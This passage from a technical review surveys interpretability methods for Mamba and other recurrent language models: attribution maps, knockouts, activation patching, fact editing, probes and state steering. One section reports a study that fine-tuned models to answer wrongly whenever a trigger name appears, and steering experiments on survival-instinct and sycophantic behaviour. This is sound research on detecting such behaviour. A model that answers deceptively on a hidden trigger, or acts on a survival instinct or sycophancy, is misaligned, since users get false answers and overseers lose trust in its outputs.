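| Gradient-weighted matrices (Mamba-Attribution) | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| MambaLRP | 0.40 | 0.22 | – | – |
| LaTIM, length of contribution (ℓ2) | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| LaTIM, ALTI | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| LaTIM, ALTI-Logit | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

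The AUC here is the probability that a random cell on the diagonals scores higher than a random cell elsewhere, so guessing gives 0.5. Average precision (AP) depends more on the highest-ranked cells. MambaLRP has no Mamba-2 scores because its rules cover only Mamba-1.

Measured by AUC, LaTIM does slightly better than the plain implicit matrices for Mamba-1 and much better for Mamba-2. The convolution might account for some of the difference, because the plain matrix leaves it out and the answer key allows a shift of only one position.

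MambaLRP's AUC of 0.40 is worse than guessing, but its AP of 0.22 is considerably better. In a square of 50 copied tokens by 50 source tokens, the three diagonals fill 148 of the 2,500 cells, so a random ranking would have an AP of about 0.06. MambaLRP seems to place some of the diagonal cells near the top of its ranking and many others near the bottom. One possible reason is that its scores can be negative, so a strong negative link would come last if the evaluation ranked them by signed value.

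Unlike the model that Pandey and colleagues trained, a model that copies arbitrary strings accurately cannot succeed by elimination. It has to get each token from the source, so the 1s in the answer key are correct for the model as a whole. The 0s are less certain, because the model also has to keep track of its place in the string and may use other tokens to do so. The task also does not determine which layer does the copying or whether the information arrives in one step. Replacing a source token and recording how the outputs of layers 3 and 4 change would test the answer key.

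Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested MambaLRP on a different task with a known answer. They hid a passkey among repeated filler sentences, at eleven depths and three text lengths, and checked whether the tokens it scored as most relevant coincided with the passkey. An instruction-tuned Mamba-2.8B retrieved the key, and MambaLRP located it accurately. As with copying, a model can't produce an arbitrary key without reading it, so this is good evidence for the method. The researchers also suggest using the measure to detect models that give right answers for irrelevant reasons. However, a low score could mean that either the model or the attribution is flawed, and this test alone can't determine which.

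### Translation alignments

When a model translates a sentence, each new word usually corresponds to one or more source words. Pitorro and Treviso compared maps from fine-tuned Mamba models with reference alignments, using the alignment error rate, which is 0 for a perfect match. One German–English set has gold-standard reference links. For two larger sets, they generated the links with an automatic alignment tool. The results for Mamba-1 with 370 million parameters were:

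| Method | Layers | German, gold links | German, automatic links | French, automatic links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | All combined | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| LaTIM, ALTI-Logit | All combined | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Implicit matrices | Best one | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Gradient-weighted matrices | Best one | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| LaTIM, length | Best one | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| LaTIM, ALTI | Best one | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

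LaTIM's contribution lengths match the references best. In Mamba-2, their error ranges from 0.35 to 0.52, compared with 0.69 to 0.85 for the implicit matrices. This is strong evidence that a map meant to recover alignments should include the convolution and the size of the values.

The comparison with MambaLRP is less even, because a single-layer method can be scored at each of this model's 48 layers, while MambaLRP is scored only once. If the reference links were also used to choose the best layer, the single-layer method has a considerable advantage. Among the methods that combine all layers, MambaLRP beats LaTIM's variant in every Mamba-1 comparison. The gap between MambaLRP and LaTIM's best layer depends on which reference links are used. It is at most 0.03 on the gold links and almost 0.2 on the automatic links.

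A prediction can also depend on words outside the correct alignment. In translating "Die Schlüssel sind hier" as "The keys are here", the reference links "are" to "sind". The model could also use "Schlüssel" to choose the plural verb, and the English words it has already written to predict the next one. An attribution that correctly credited all of these words would have a higher error rate than one that selected only "sind".

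### Whether the tests measure the same thing

MambaLRP ranks last by AUC in the copying test but first in the perturbation tests in its own paper. These results are compatible because the copying test measures how well a map links one token to another, while the perturbation tests measure how well a ranking predicts the effect on a class logit. For example, if one layer copies a word but later layers don't use it, the word should appear on the diagonal of the copying layer's map but have a low attribution score.

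Segmentation tests, such as those by Zimerman and colleagues, measure plausibility, which may differ from faithfulness when a model relies on something outside the object. In one ImageNet picture, MambaLRP highlighted a watermark in Chinese, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues concluded that it influenced the prediction. If they are right, a faithful map of that prediction would score worse on a segmentation test than a map that covered only the object, because the faithful map would also mark the watermark.

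No study has yet compared LaTIM with the method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues by measuring how predictions respond to changed inputs, which would settle more. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues published before LaTIM existed, and Pitorro and Treviso evaluate LaTIM on copying, translation and retrieval without measuring this response. The fine-tuned translation models would suit a joint test. For each translated word, one could remove the source word that each method ranks highest, once by deletion and once by masking, and measure how far the translated word's logit falls. Removing a random source word would give a lower reference point, and the largest drop from removing each source word in turn would give an upper one.

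## Blocking and patching the flow of information

Removing a word from the input changes everything the model computes from it, so to trace the route a word's information takes, researchers change one quantity inside the model and let the rest of the computation run. A knockout blocks a connection between two tokens or components. Activation patching replaces an internal vector with the one the model computed for a different text. Both methods work on linear layers, but "block token $j$" can mean several different experiments in those layers.

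### Two kinds of knockout

If the values in the earlier three-token delta-rule example are 1, 2 and 3, the weights $-0.48$, $0.36$ and $0.8$ give an output of 2.64. We can knock out token 3 by setting its weight to zero, which leaves an output of 0.24. We can also skip its whole update, in which case the state stays at $(1, 2)$ and the output is 2.0.

Token 3 supplies nearly all of the output according to the first experiment and about a quarter according to the second. The difference of 1.76 is older content that token 3 erased. Setting the weight to zero removes what token 3 added but leaves the older content erased, while skipping the update also restores that content.

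Setting a token's weight to zero and skipping its update can move the output in opposite directions. If token 3 had the value 1, the output would be 1.04. Setting its weight to zero would lower the output to 0.24, while skipping its update would raise it to 2.0. If the value were instead 2.2, which the state already returns for token 3's key, skipping the update would not change the output.

With a forget gate, there is a third possibility, because one can skip the write and the erasure but still let the gate shrink the old state:

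| Change to token 3 | Delta rule | Delta rule with a forget gate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Set its weight to zero | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Skip its write and erasure, keep the gate | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Skip the whole step | 2.0 | 2.0 |

(The two versions give the same output in the first row only by coincidence.) Anyone reporting a knockout in a delta-rule layer therefore has to state whether they removed the token's contribution or its update, and what happened to the gate.

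Zeroing the weight and skipping the update are both valid. Zeroing the weight shows whether later computation depends on what the token's value added at that position. It matches the implicit attention matrix by construction, so the change in the layer's own output can't test the matrix, and only the effect on the prediction is informative. Skipping the update shows what the layer would have retrieved if it had never stored the token, which is closer to what people usually mean by "without this token".

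The gap is smaller in Mamba. *Kalman Delta Networks* (2026) notes that Mamba adds its write directly instead of applying a correction that depends on the key. Skipping only the write therefore removes exactly the token's contribution. But Mamba's step size controls both writing and forgetting, so setting it to zero also keeps information the token would have erased.

Blocking a connection is also ambiguous in softmax attention. Experimenters often set the connection's score to minus infinity before the softmax, which redistributes its weight among the other tokens. Zeroing the weight after the softmax leaves the other weights unchanged. In the same example, the first method applied to token 3 lowers the output from 2.21 to 1.73, and the second lowers it to 1.08. A linear layer without a denominator doesn't normalize its weights, so blocking one token doesn't change the weights of the others.

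### Where to intervene

The possible sites range from one number to everything the model holds at a position.

| Site | Typical change | What the change reaches |
|---|---|---|
| One weight | Subtract $A_{ij} v_j$ from the readout at $i$ | Position $i$ only, within this layer |
| One write | Set $v_j$ or $\beta_j$ to zero, or skip the step | Every later position that would read it |
| The state at one position | Replace $S_t$ with the state from another text | What the recurrence holds from all tokens up to $t$ |
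| A channel or head | Set its output to zero | All pairs of tokens at once |
| The convolution | Replace the term for one offset | Values, and usually keys, queries or gates too |
| The residual stream | Replace the vector at one layer and position | All later layers, by every route |

In Mamba-2, groups of heads share the vectors that write to and read from the state, so removing one state dimension affects every head in the group, as *GHOST* (2026) points out. Replacing the state leaves part of the layer's memory unchanged, because the convolution separately stores the last few inputs.

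A patch affects the output only if the change lasts until the model reads the state. In the delta-rule example, suppose we replace the state after token 2, $(1, 2)$, with $(5, 7)$. A query of $(0, 1)$ would immediately read 7 instead of 2, but after token 3's update it reads 2.52 instead of 2.64. Token 3 overwrites most of the difference, so the patch has almost no effect even though the old state held information that the query could have read. Patching just before the readout shows what the state contains at that moment, while patching earlier also tests whether the information lasts.

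Gates cause a similar problem. When a layer multiplies a readout by a gate, restoring only one of them may not restore the layer's output. For example, if both are 1 for one text and 0 for another, copying either one alone from the first run into the second leaves the product at 0.

### Locating and editing facts

The first detailed causal study of Mamba dates from April 2024. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, compared Mamba-2.8b, then the largest model of its family, with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. They gave the model a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", which it completes with "basketball", and a second prompt with "Pelé" as the subject. They then ran the second prompt again with one internal vector copied from the first. The indirect effect of that vector is the share of the lost probability that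 it restores:

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

For example, if "basketball" has a probability of 0.8 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.45 after patching, the indirect effect is 0.5.

Averaged over 400 facts, residual-stream patches had strong effects at the subject's last token in early to middle layers and at the prompt's last token in later layers. Earlier work on GPT models had found the same pattern. The effect shifted sharply from the subject's last token to the prompt's at about layer 46, after which restoring the prompt's last token alone recovered the full probability.

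Mamba's components don't divide by position as neatly as a transformer's. In transformers, the feed-forward networks matter mainly at the subject, and attention matters mainly at the end of the prompt. In Mamba, the recurrence's output had a strong effect only at the end, but no component had a strong effect only at the subject. The output gate came closest, but its effects were weak.

Sharma and colleagues then restored a residual-stream vector while holding one component at its corrupted value, to see which component carried the effect. Blocking the layer's output did the most damage, and they conclude that the output projection $W_o$ plays a critical role, which seems too strong. The layer's output is $W_o(s \odot g)$, where $s$ is the recurrence's output and $g$ the gate, so blocking it also blocks $s$ and $g$. They tried to isolate $W_o$ by subtracting the separate effects of $s$ and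 $g$, but restoring $s$ and $g$ together would completely restore the output. The remainder therefore measures how $s$ and $g$ interact, as in the example where both factors must be 1, and needn't reflect anything special about $W_o$.

Editing gives a different kind of evidence. ROME, a method that Kevin Meng and colleagues developed for transformers, treats a weight matrix as a memory that maps keys to values. It finds a value vector $v_*$ that would make the model give a new answer, and then makes a rank-one change $\Delta$ to the matrix so that

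$$(W + \Delta)\,k_* \approx v_*$$

where $k_*$ is the matrix's input at the last token of the subject. An edit might make the model name England as the country whose president is Emmanuel Macron. A good edit should also hold for paraphrases and leave other facts alone, so that Joe Biden remains the president of the United States.

Sharma and colleagues tested 2,000 such edits on three matrices in every layer. Edits to each matrix could score well over a range of early to middle layers, and edits to $W_o$ gave the best results overall. Edits to the gate's matrix worked in many layers but failed abruptly in some middle ones. Edits to either the gate's matrix or $W_o$ after about layer 43 generalised poorly to paraphrases, which agrees with the patching results.

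The agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because edits succeeded in many places. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge earlier work on transformers, which found that the locations patching identifies aren't necessarily the best ones to edit. A successful edit shows that changing a matrix can change the answer, but the original fact may be stored elsewhere.

They also used one linear function per relation, averaged over five examples, to approximate how the model gets from the subject's vector to the answer. This function reproduced more than half of the model's correct answers for 10 of 26 factual relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. For the remaining relations, a single linear function is evidently too simple in either architecture.

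### Cutting one connection

Attention knockout was harder to transfer to Mamba. Mor Geva and colleagues had used it in transformers to block the path from one token to another over several layers. In Mamba, Sharma and colleagues first took the readout at a later position $q$ and subtracted what token $k$ had contributed through the recurrence. The model could often still use information from token $k$ in copying and factual recall.

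This is possible because of the convolution, which covers four positions in Mamba-2.8b, so the inputs to the recurrence at $k+1$, $k+2$ and $k+3$ also contain token $k$. If the filter spread a token evenly over four positions and the query weighted them equally, cutting the one core weight would remove only a quarter of the token's contribution, ignoring the nonlinearity. The other three quarters are difficult to subtract because the SiLU after the convolution acts on a mix of neighbouring tokens, and its output can't be split exactly between them. The version of Mamba-2 that Pitorro and Treviso retrained without this activation would allow an exact subtraction along the value path, though the token could still affect the layer's keys, queries and step sizes.

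Sharma and colleagues therefore used a blunter intervention, replacing a token's input to the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. This blocks the token's specific information from reaching any later position. They tested it on 700 facts, in windows of ten layers. Blocking the non-subject tokens in early to middle layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 50%. Blocking the subject lowered it most in the early layers and again in layers 43–48. The early drop probably occurs because the model is assembling a name from several tokens, and the later one because it is passing the retrieved information to the end of the prompt. Because the intervention also affects the positions between the subject and the last token, it can't show that the subject's information travels directly to the last token.

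A year later, *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) again tested single connections, setting individual entries of the implicit attention matrix to zero in nine consecutive layers and measuring the probability of the correct next token. The test used 672 factual prompts that all the models answered correctly. It covered Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 in several sizes, Falcon-Mamba and GPT-2, with Llama 3 and Mistral as additional transformers.

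In every model, cutting the path from the subject to the last token in the later middle layers clearly lowered the probability of the correct answer. This extends the earlier result about the subject's late influence to models other than Mamba-2.8b, using a more specific intervention. Cutting the path from the first token mattered in GPT-2 but not in the state-space models. GPT-2 depended on the words that express the relation, such as "is owned by", in its earliest layers, while the Mamba models depended on them in later layers.

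Endy and colleagues regard their success as an answer to the earlier doubts about single connections. The two findings are compatible, because if the probability falls even though some information leaks past a knockout, the path matters. A small drop is harder to interpret, since the leak may have hidden a larger effect.

The leak might also explain part of the difference in relation words. After the convolution, the first few words following the subject contain some of the subject's information, so knocking them out would remove some of that information too. Testing these words separately from the rest of the relation would show how much this matters.

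In Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, blocking the last token's connection to itself in the final layers raised the probability of the correct answer, and in Mamba-1 the probability rose to nearly 1 regardless of where it started. This result remains unexplained. The connection may normally suppress the correct answer, or blocking it may just make the output distribution more sharply peaked. Sharpening would also push the correct answer's probability towards 1, because the models already ranked that token first on all of these prompts. Repeating the knockout on prompts that the model gets wrong would separate the two explanations. If the wrong answer also rises to nearly 1, the knockout is only making the model more confident.

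Endy and colleagues also divided each layer's features by how quickly they lose information. Knocking out the slowest third between the subject and the last token had about the same effect as knocking out all of them, while knocking out the fastest third had little or no effect. The formula roughly predicts this, because a feature that loses information within a few tokens retains almost none of it by the end of the prompt. The experiment suggests that the division is useful even though it uses only the learned decay parameters and ignores the step sizes, which also affect how long a feature retains information.

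Comparisons between models should account for the width of the window. A nine-layer window covers 37.5% of the layers in the smallest models, and the knockouts impaired these models much more than the larger ones. Endy and colleagues recommend narrower windows for small models.

### The indirect-object task

Patching can also show how several layers work together on a task. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a model with 370 million parameters on two-sentence prompts. For example, the first sentence might be "Friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office", and the second breaks off after "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The correct continuation is "Lucas", the only name that appears just once. The model answers about 96% of these prompts correctly.

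They patched each layer's input at each position with the vector from a prompt that had a different answer. Patching had the largest effects in layers 0 and 39 of 48. Setting a layer's output to zero also had the largest effects in these two layers.

Layer 0 could matter because it prepares each token separately or because it moves information between tokens. To find out which, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replaced the convolution's inputs at every position in every layer with those from the other prompt. This removed any task-specific exchange between tokens. They then restored one layer at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Every set of restored layers included 39 and 15, but 82% of the sets left out layer 0, so it seems to work mostly on individual tokens. The method can't detect exchanges common to both prompts, such as those that handle their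 shared sentence structure.

Inside layer 39, each name entered the recurrence one position late. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched the four terms of the convolution separately and found that only the term that brings information from the previous token mattered. They also found that the term for three positions back was always zero, probably because of a bug in Mamba's training code. The convolution in this model therefore covers three positions instead of the four that Sharma and colleagues give for Mamba-2.8b. The filter's weights are worth checking before a single-connection knockout, since they determine how far a token's information can spread.

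Because of the shift, a large core weight on the comma after "Isaac" may mean that layer 39 is retrieving "Isaac", just as a weight on "cabinet" could stand for "keys" in the earlier example.

The strongest evidence came from editing activations to change the model's answer. For each name and position, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged 50 to 100 of the vectors that enter layer 39's recurrence one token after the name. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's made the model prefer the new name more than 95% of the time. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but those from the fourth and fifth, where names appear for the second time, were much less compatible with the others. The model therefore seems to represent a repeated name differently, and earlier layers must have produced part of that difference.

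Layer 39 passes its result on at the last position. In a reduced circuit found by edge attribution patching, removing the layer's outgoing connections from all other positions lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every possible patch from gradients, so it doesn't need a separate run for each one. The study covers one small model and four sentence templates, and the role of layer 15 is still unclear.

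### Where key–value associations form

Researchers can compare architectures under the same intervention by training small models on one task. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) uses associative recall, in which a prompt lists pairs of keys and values, such as A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1, and then repeats a key. If the repeated key is C, the correct answer is 3.

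Transformers usually solve this by induction in two layers. The first copies information about each key to the position of its value, and the second finds the value that carries a matching key. To test for induction, Arora and colleagues changed the relevant key in the prompt, which made the model fail. They then restored the original vector at one position in the input to the second layer. If restoring it at the value recovers the answer, the first layer had stored the association there. If restoring it works only at the final position, where the key appears again as the query, the first layer had already retrieved the answer.

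The table gives the probability of the correct answer, in percent, for the widest models:

| Architecture | Original | Key changed | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
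| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention, behaves like the transformer. Mamba and DeltaNet perform the whole task in the first layer. Consistent with this, a one-layer Mamba reached 96% accuracy, slightly more than the two-layer version, while a one-layer transformer failed.

These patches couldn't show what happens inside Mamba's first layer, so Arora and colleagues restored the output of its short convolution at individual positions. In nine of the ten trained models that had learned the task at all, the information about a key appeared at the position of the next key. In the sequence A 2 C 3, for instance, the convolution brings both A and 2 to the position of C, and the recurrence later retrieves the association from there. They count this as a form of induction because association and retrieval are still separate steps,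 although both occur within one layer.

Mamba failed to learn the task without the convolution or with a filter that covered only the current token, but it learned once the filter covered two tokens. The shifted names in layer 39 of the pretrained Mamba are consistent with this result, because the convolution there also moves an item forward before the recurrence stores it.

But this reliance on the convolution depends on the task. In a second task, a variable number of tokens could separate a key from its value, as "had some" separates "John" from "chicken" in "John had some chicken". Mamba reached 93.4% on this task without a convolution, and restoring the vector at the value now recovered most of its performance. Without the short-range route, the model had learned the two-layer solution that transformers use. Removing a component before training thus shows whether a model can learn without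 it. But the resulting model may work differently, so finding out what an existing model uses requires patching that model.

DeltaNet is the only delta-rule layer in these causal studies. Arora and colleagues ran the convolution experiments only on Mamba and Based, so it is still unknown whether DeltaNet's convolution also forms the associations. They also report that they accidentally gave every architecture position embeddings, which recurrent models don't normally have and which generally made them slightly worse. This mistake matters more for the accuracy figures than for the clear contrast between restoring the value and restoring the query.

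### Removing channels in place of heads

In large transformers, researchers often study copying by removing induction heads, the attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. Mamba's channels don't come with attention patterns that identify them in this way. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, ranked channels by gradients instead. If $u_c$ is channel $c$ of what the recurrent block adds to the residual stream and $y$ is the correct token, the score is

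$$s_c = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\,u_c\, \frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial u_c}\right|\,\right]$$

They repeated one token several times among random tokens and measured the probability the model assigned to the tokens that had followed it. They then removed either the highest-ranked channels or the same number of random ones. The table shows the percentage of this recall signal lost, first for the highest-ranked channels and then for the random ones. Positive numbers mean a loss, which the paper's text implies but its table doesn't state.

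| Model | 1% removed | 5% removed | 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 67.8 / −91.7 | 98.4 / 6.2 | 94.2 / 58.3 |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | −17.2 / 9.6 | 68.2 / 43.2 | 96.9 / 58.9 |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 11.2 / 35.7 | 92.6 / 11.0 | 90.4 / 38.5 |

Removing 5% or 10% of channels did more damage in all three models when the channels were high-ranking than when they were random. At 1%, this was true only of Mamba-130M, where the comparison is odd because removing random channels nearly doubled the recall signal. At 10%, random removal also destroyed much of the signal, so the 5% results are the most informative.

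In a second experiment, the models had to pick out one of five similar episodes in a longer prompt. Removing 5% of the channels, chosen by rank, reduced the signal in Mamba-130M by 64.1%, compared with 27.3% when the channels were chosen at random. For RecurrentGemma, the reductions were 65.2% and 44.0%.

Bajaj and colleagues call the high-ranking channels "functionally analogous" to induction heads and explicitly don't claim a one-to-one match. Even this weaker claim needs another control, because their score is a first-order estimate of how much removing a channel would change the probability of the correct token. Removing the highest-ranked channels should therefore do more damage than removing random ones, whatever their function. Induction heads, by contrast, are identified by what they attend to. Ranking channels by the same score on an unrelated task, and removing the top-ranked ones,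 would show whether the recall channels are specific to copying or important to the model in general.

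## Reading and editing the recurrent state

Knockouts and patches show which routes carry information, but not what the information is. To find out, researchers usually look for directions in a model's activations that correspond to something recognisable, such as a name or a true statement. In a recurrent model, they can look in the residual stream, where tools made for transformers need almost no changes, or in the recurrent state itself.

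### Tools that need only a residual stream

Mamba and RWKV layers add their output to the residual vector $h$ just as transformer layers do, $h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$, but $F$ contains a recurrence instead of attention. Several popular tools use only $h$, not token-to-token weights, so they don't need an attention matrix. These include probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations; steering vectors, which are directions that an experimenter adds to activations to change a model's behaviour; and ordinary sparse autoencoders, which can supply the features for attribution graphs.

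In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) ran an early test of this on Mamba and RWKV. One of their tools was the tuned lens, which predicts the next token from the vector at an intermediate layer. It applies a linear map and offset, learned separately for each layer, and then the model's own output embedding. In Mamba models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and a 3-billion-parameter RWKV, the predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers. In Mamba's earliest layers, the lens mostly returned the input tokens. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's use of one embedding matrix for both input and output, which is unrelated to recurrence.

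They also fine-tuned models to answer questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob" and correctly when it contained "Alice". They then tested whether a probe trained on easy "Alice" questions could recover the right answers to hard "Bob" questions. Across eleven tasks, logistic regression averaged an AUC of 0.76 in Mamba-2.8B and 0.69 in a similar transformer, where guessing gives 0.5. Results varied widely between tasks in both models, and in Mamba they ranged from 0.97 on one task to about 0.5 on two others.

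Steering worked less well. The steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for answers that show a behaviour, such as a survival instinct, and answers that don't. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in the transformer, and barely affected sycophancy in either. These are the largest effects found at any layer, so steering at a layer chosen in advance would probably do less.

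Paulo and colleagues then computed the same kind of difference for the recurrent state. Adding it to the state also steered both Mamba and RWKV. Steering the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. This makes sense because changing the residual vector also changes what the layers write into their states. For their free-text examples, they added the state vector once, at the last token before the reply, and the recurrence carried it forward. A vector contrasting "Use French" with "Write in English" made RWKV tell a story in French about dogs. How long such an edit lasts depends on the forget gates. With a constant gate of 0.99, half of it is gone after 69 tokens.

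### Do the two architectures learn the same features?

If Mamba and transformers learned the same features, a dictionary of features from one could guide work on the other. Nagaraj, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, compared sparse-autoencoder features from the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They matched each Mamba feature to the Pythia feature with the highest Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does. They report that 12,285 of the 12,288 Mamba features align with a Pythia feature, and they take this as preliminary evidence that different networks learn the same concepts.

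That figure makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. Features count as "aligned" if their similarity is above 0.35, a threshold taken from the observed range, and the highest similarity for any feature was only 0.41. If two features fire equally often, a similarity of 0.41 means they share only 58% of their firings.

The paper also reports no chance level for feature similarity. If one Pythia feature fired on every token, its similarity to any Mamba feature would equal the Mamba feature's firing rate. Mamba features that fired on 35 to 41% of tokens would then all count as aligned, whatever they represented. This remains possible because the paper gives no firing rates. Nearly all the best matches fall between 0.35 and 0.41, which would be odd if they reflected thousands of separate concepts. Random pairs of features with the same firing rates would provide a baseline, as Nagaraj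 and colleagues suggest for future work.

The models and dictionaries don't match either. Mamba-130M has nearly twice as many parameters as Pythia-70M and 24 layers instead of six. The Pythia dictionary is larger, with 32,768 features, which gives each Mamba feature more candidates for a match. The smaller Mamba dictionary may also force unrelated patterns to share a feature, which could explain the paper's main example of a difference. In that example, a Mamba feature fires on timestamps, slashes in web addresses and hyphens, while its closest match in Pythia fires only after timestamps in tables. Nagaraj and colleagues hypothesize that Mamba's fixed-size state causes the mixture, but they acknowledge the problem with the dictionaries.

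They also expect circuit analysis and causal tracing to transfer well to state-space models. Even a perfect match between the models' features wouldn't imply this, because different mechanisms can produce the same features in the residual stream. For example, Mamba and softmax-attention models form key–value associations in different places when they learn the same recall task.

### What a probe of the state can show

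*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists questions about recurrent states that transformer research has not addressed. The questions include how states store and update information, whether several features share the same directions, and how to trace causal effects across updates.

Probes can test what a state stores, but a successful probe shows only that information is present, not that a later query reads it. Suppose a state holds the values 5 and 7 under two orthogonal keys, and every later query equals the second key. A probe can recover the 5 perfectly even though the model never uses it.

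A linear probe on the flattened state can also give every entry of $S$ its own weight, and most such weightings don't correspond to any single query. A query $q$ retrieves $Sq$, and projecting the result onto a direction $u$ gives $u^\top S q$. Restricting the probe's weights to the form $u q^\top$, with $q$ taken from queries the model produces, would bring the probe closer to what the layer can retrieve. Testing whether the model uses that information would still require editing the stored value and checking whether the prediction changes.

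The size of a state component is not a good guide to its importance. *SPARE* (Wan, Zheng and Chen, 2026) studied a 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet whose heads each have a state of 256 by 256 numbers. In most heads, far fewer than 256 directions held 95% of the state's squared magnitude, though the number varied a lot between heads. But compressing the states to a quarter of their memory lowered accuracy on a four-choice retrieval test from 70.5% to 60.4%. Giving all heads the same number of directions lowered accuracy by another 14 to 23 points across the compressed sizes tested, even though it slightly improved language-modelling loss at the smaller sizes. The method chooses directions from typical keys rather than from the state itself, and its errors can build up over many updates, so this isn't a clean test of what the small components do. Still, the result is a reason not to judge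 a simplified description of a state by reconstruction error alone.

A failed probe is ambiguous too. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older kind of recurrent network, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens. They then tried to replace one stored token with another by editing the final state. The table shows how often the network went on to produce the edited sequence, for different state sizes:

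| Edit | 64 | 128 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a linear subspace for one position | 0% | 1% | 91% | 100% |
| Swap linear subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens | 1% | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Change the token at one scale | 87% | 89% | 95% | 94% |

The smallest networks repeat sequences almost perfectly, but linear edits fail on them. These networks store a token along the same direction wherever it occurs and mark its position by magnitude. Suppose the scales for three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The total along token a's direction is then one of eight numbers: 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.11, 1, 1.01, 1.1 or 1.11. The third token is a for every second number, so no threshold on the total can separate sequences with a in third position from those without it. The network avoids the problem by producing the token with the largest scale, subtracting it, and moving on to the next.

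A linear probe and a small neural network both failed to decode such states, but a probe that subtracts tokens one by one recovered them with 98% accuracy. Making a probe more flexible is therefore not always enough. The scale edit also worked in the large networks, even though they have separate linear subspaces for the positions, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the network uses the format the edit assumes.

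Csordás and colleagues did not test state-space models, and GRUs pass their state through a nonlinearity that Mamba and Gated DeltaNet don't have. But a forget gate also gives stored values different scales. If three tokens write under the same key with a gate of 0.1, the state holds their values at scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, this time with the latest token largest. It is unknown whether trained models use these differences in scale.

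### Channels that retain early tokens

Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, measured forgetting and also performed an intervention. They gave Falcon-Mamba-7B a list of statements such as "Mike likes Sara. Olivier likes Alice.", then repeated one subject and verb and checked whether the model supplied the right name. The model was most accurate for statements at the beginning and end of the list and least accurate for those in the middle.

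To find which channels preserve the early statements, they multiplied each state dimension's forget factors over the whole context. A channel counted as long-term memory if more than 70% of its dimensions kept at least 70% of their initial content. Keeping 70% over 100 tokens requires an average forget factor of about 0.996. The long-term memory channels were concentrated in a few layers, especially layer 17. The intervention matters because this measure covers only retention, not what a channel writes or whether later tokens read it.

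Airlangga and colleagues set the forget factors of long-memory channels to zero at the first statement, in the three layers with the most such channels. Recall of that statement fell sharply, while the same change to random channels had little effect. Smaller experiments on Mamba-1.4B gave similar results, although a strong effect required changing more layers.

They describe the intervention as blocking early information from entering the channels, but under their update equation, $h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t$, setting $\bar A_t$ to zero erases what the state held before token $t$ and keeps that token's own write. If they zeroed $\bar A_t$ at every token of "Mike likes Sara", the channels would lose "Mike" and "likes" but keep "Sara". The model may have failed because it lost the subject it needed to find the answer, not the answer itself.

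The random channels are also a weaker control than they seem. A channel that decays quickly will have lost the first statement by the time of the question, so erasing that channel early changes little. Still, recall of the first statement seems to depend on information in the slow channels. Zeroing the slow channels' writes, $\bar B_t x_t$, at the first statement would test the original claim more directly.

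The paper's account of repetition contradicts itself. Mamba's recall from the middle of the list was worse when every statement used the same verb, which the abstract attributes to a greater tendency to forget. But in the paper's measurements on synthetic sequences, frequent repetition went with smaller step sizes, which make Mamba forget more slowly and write less to the state. If the same pattern holds in the recall task, faster forgetting can't explain the poor recall, though weak writes might.

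### A dictionary of writes

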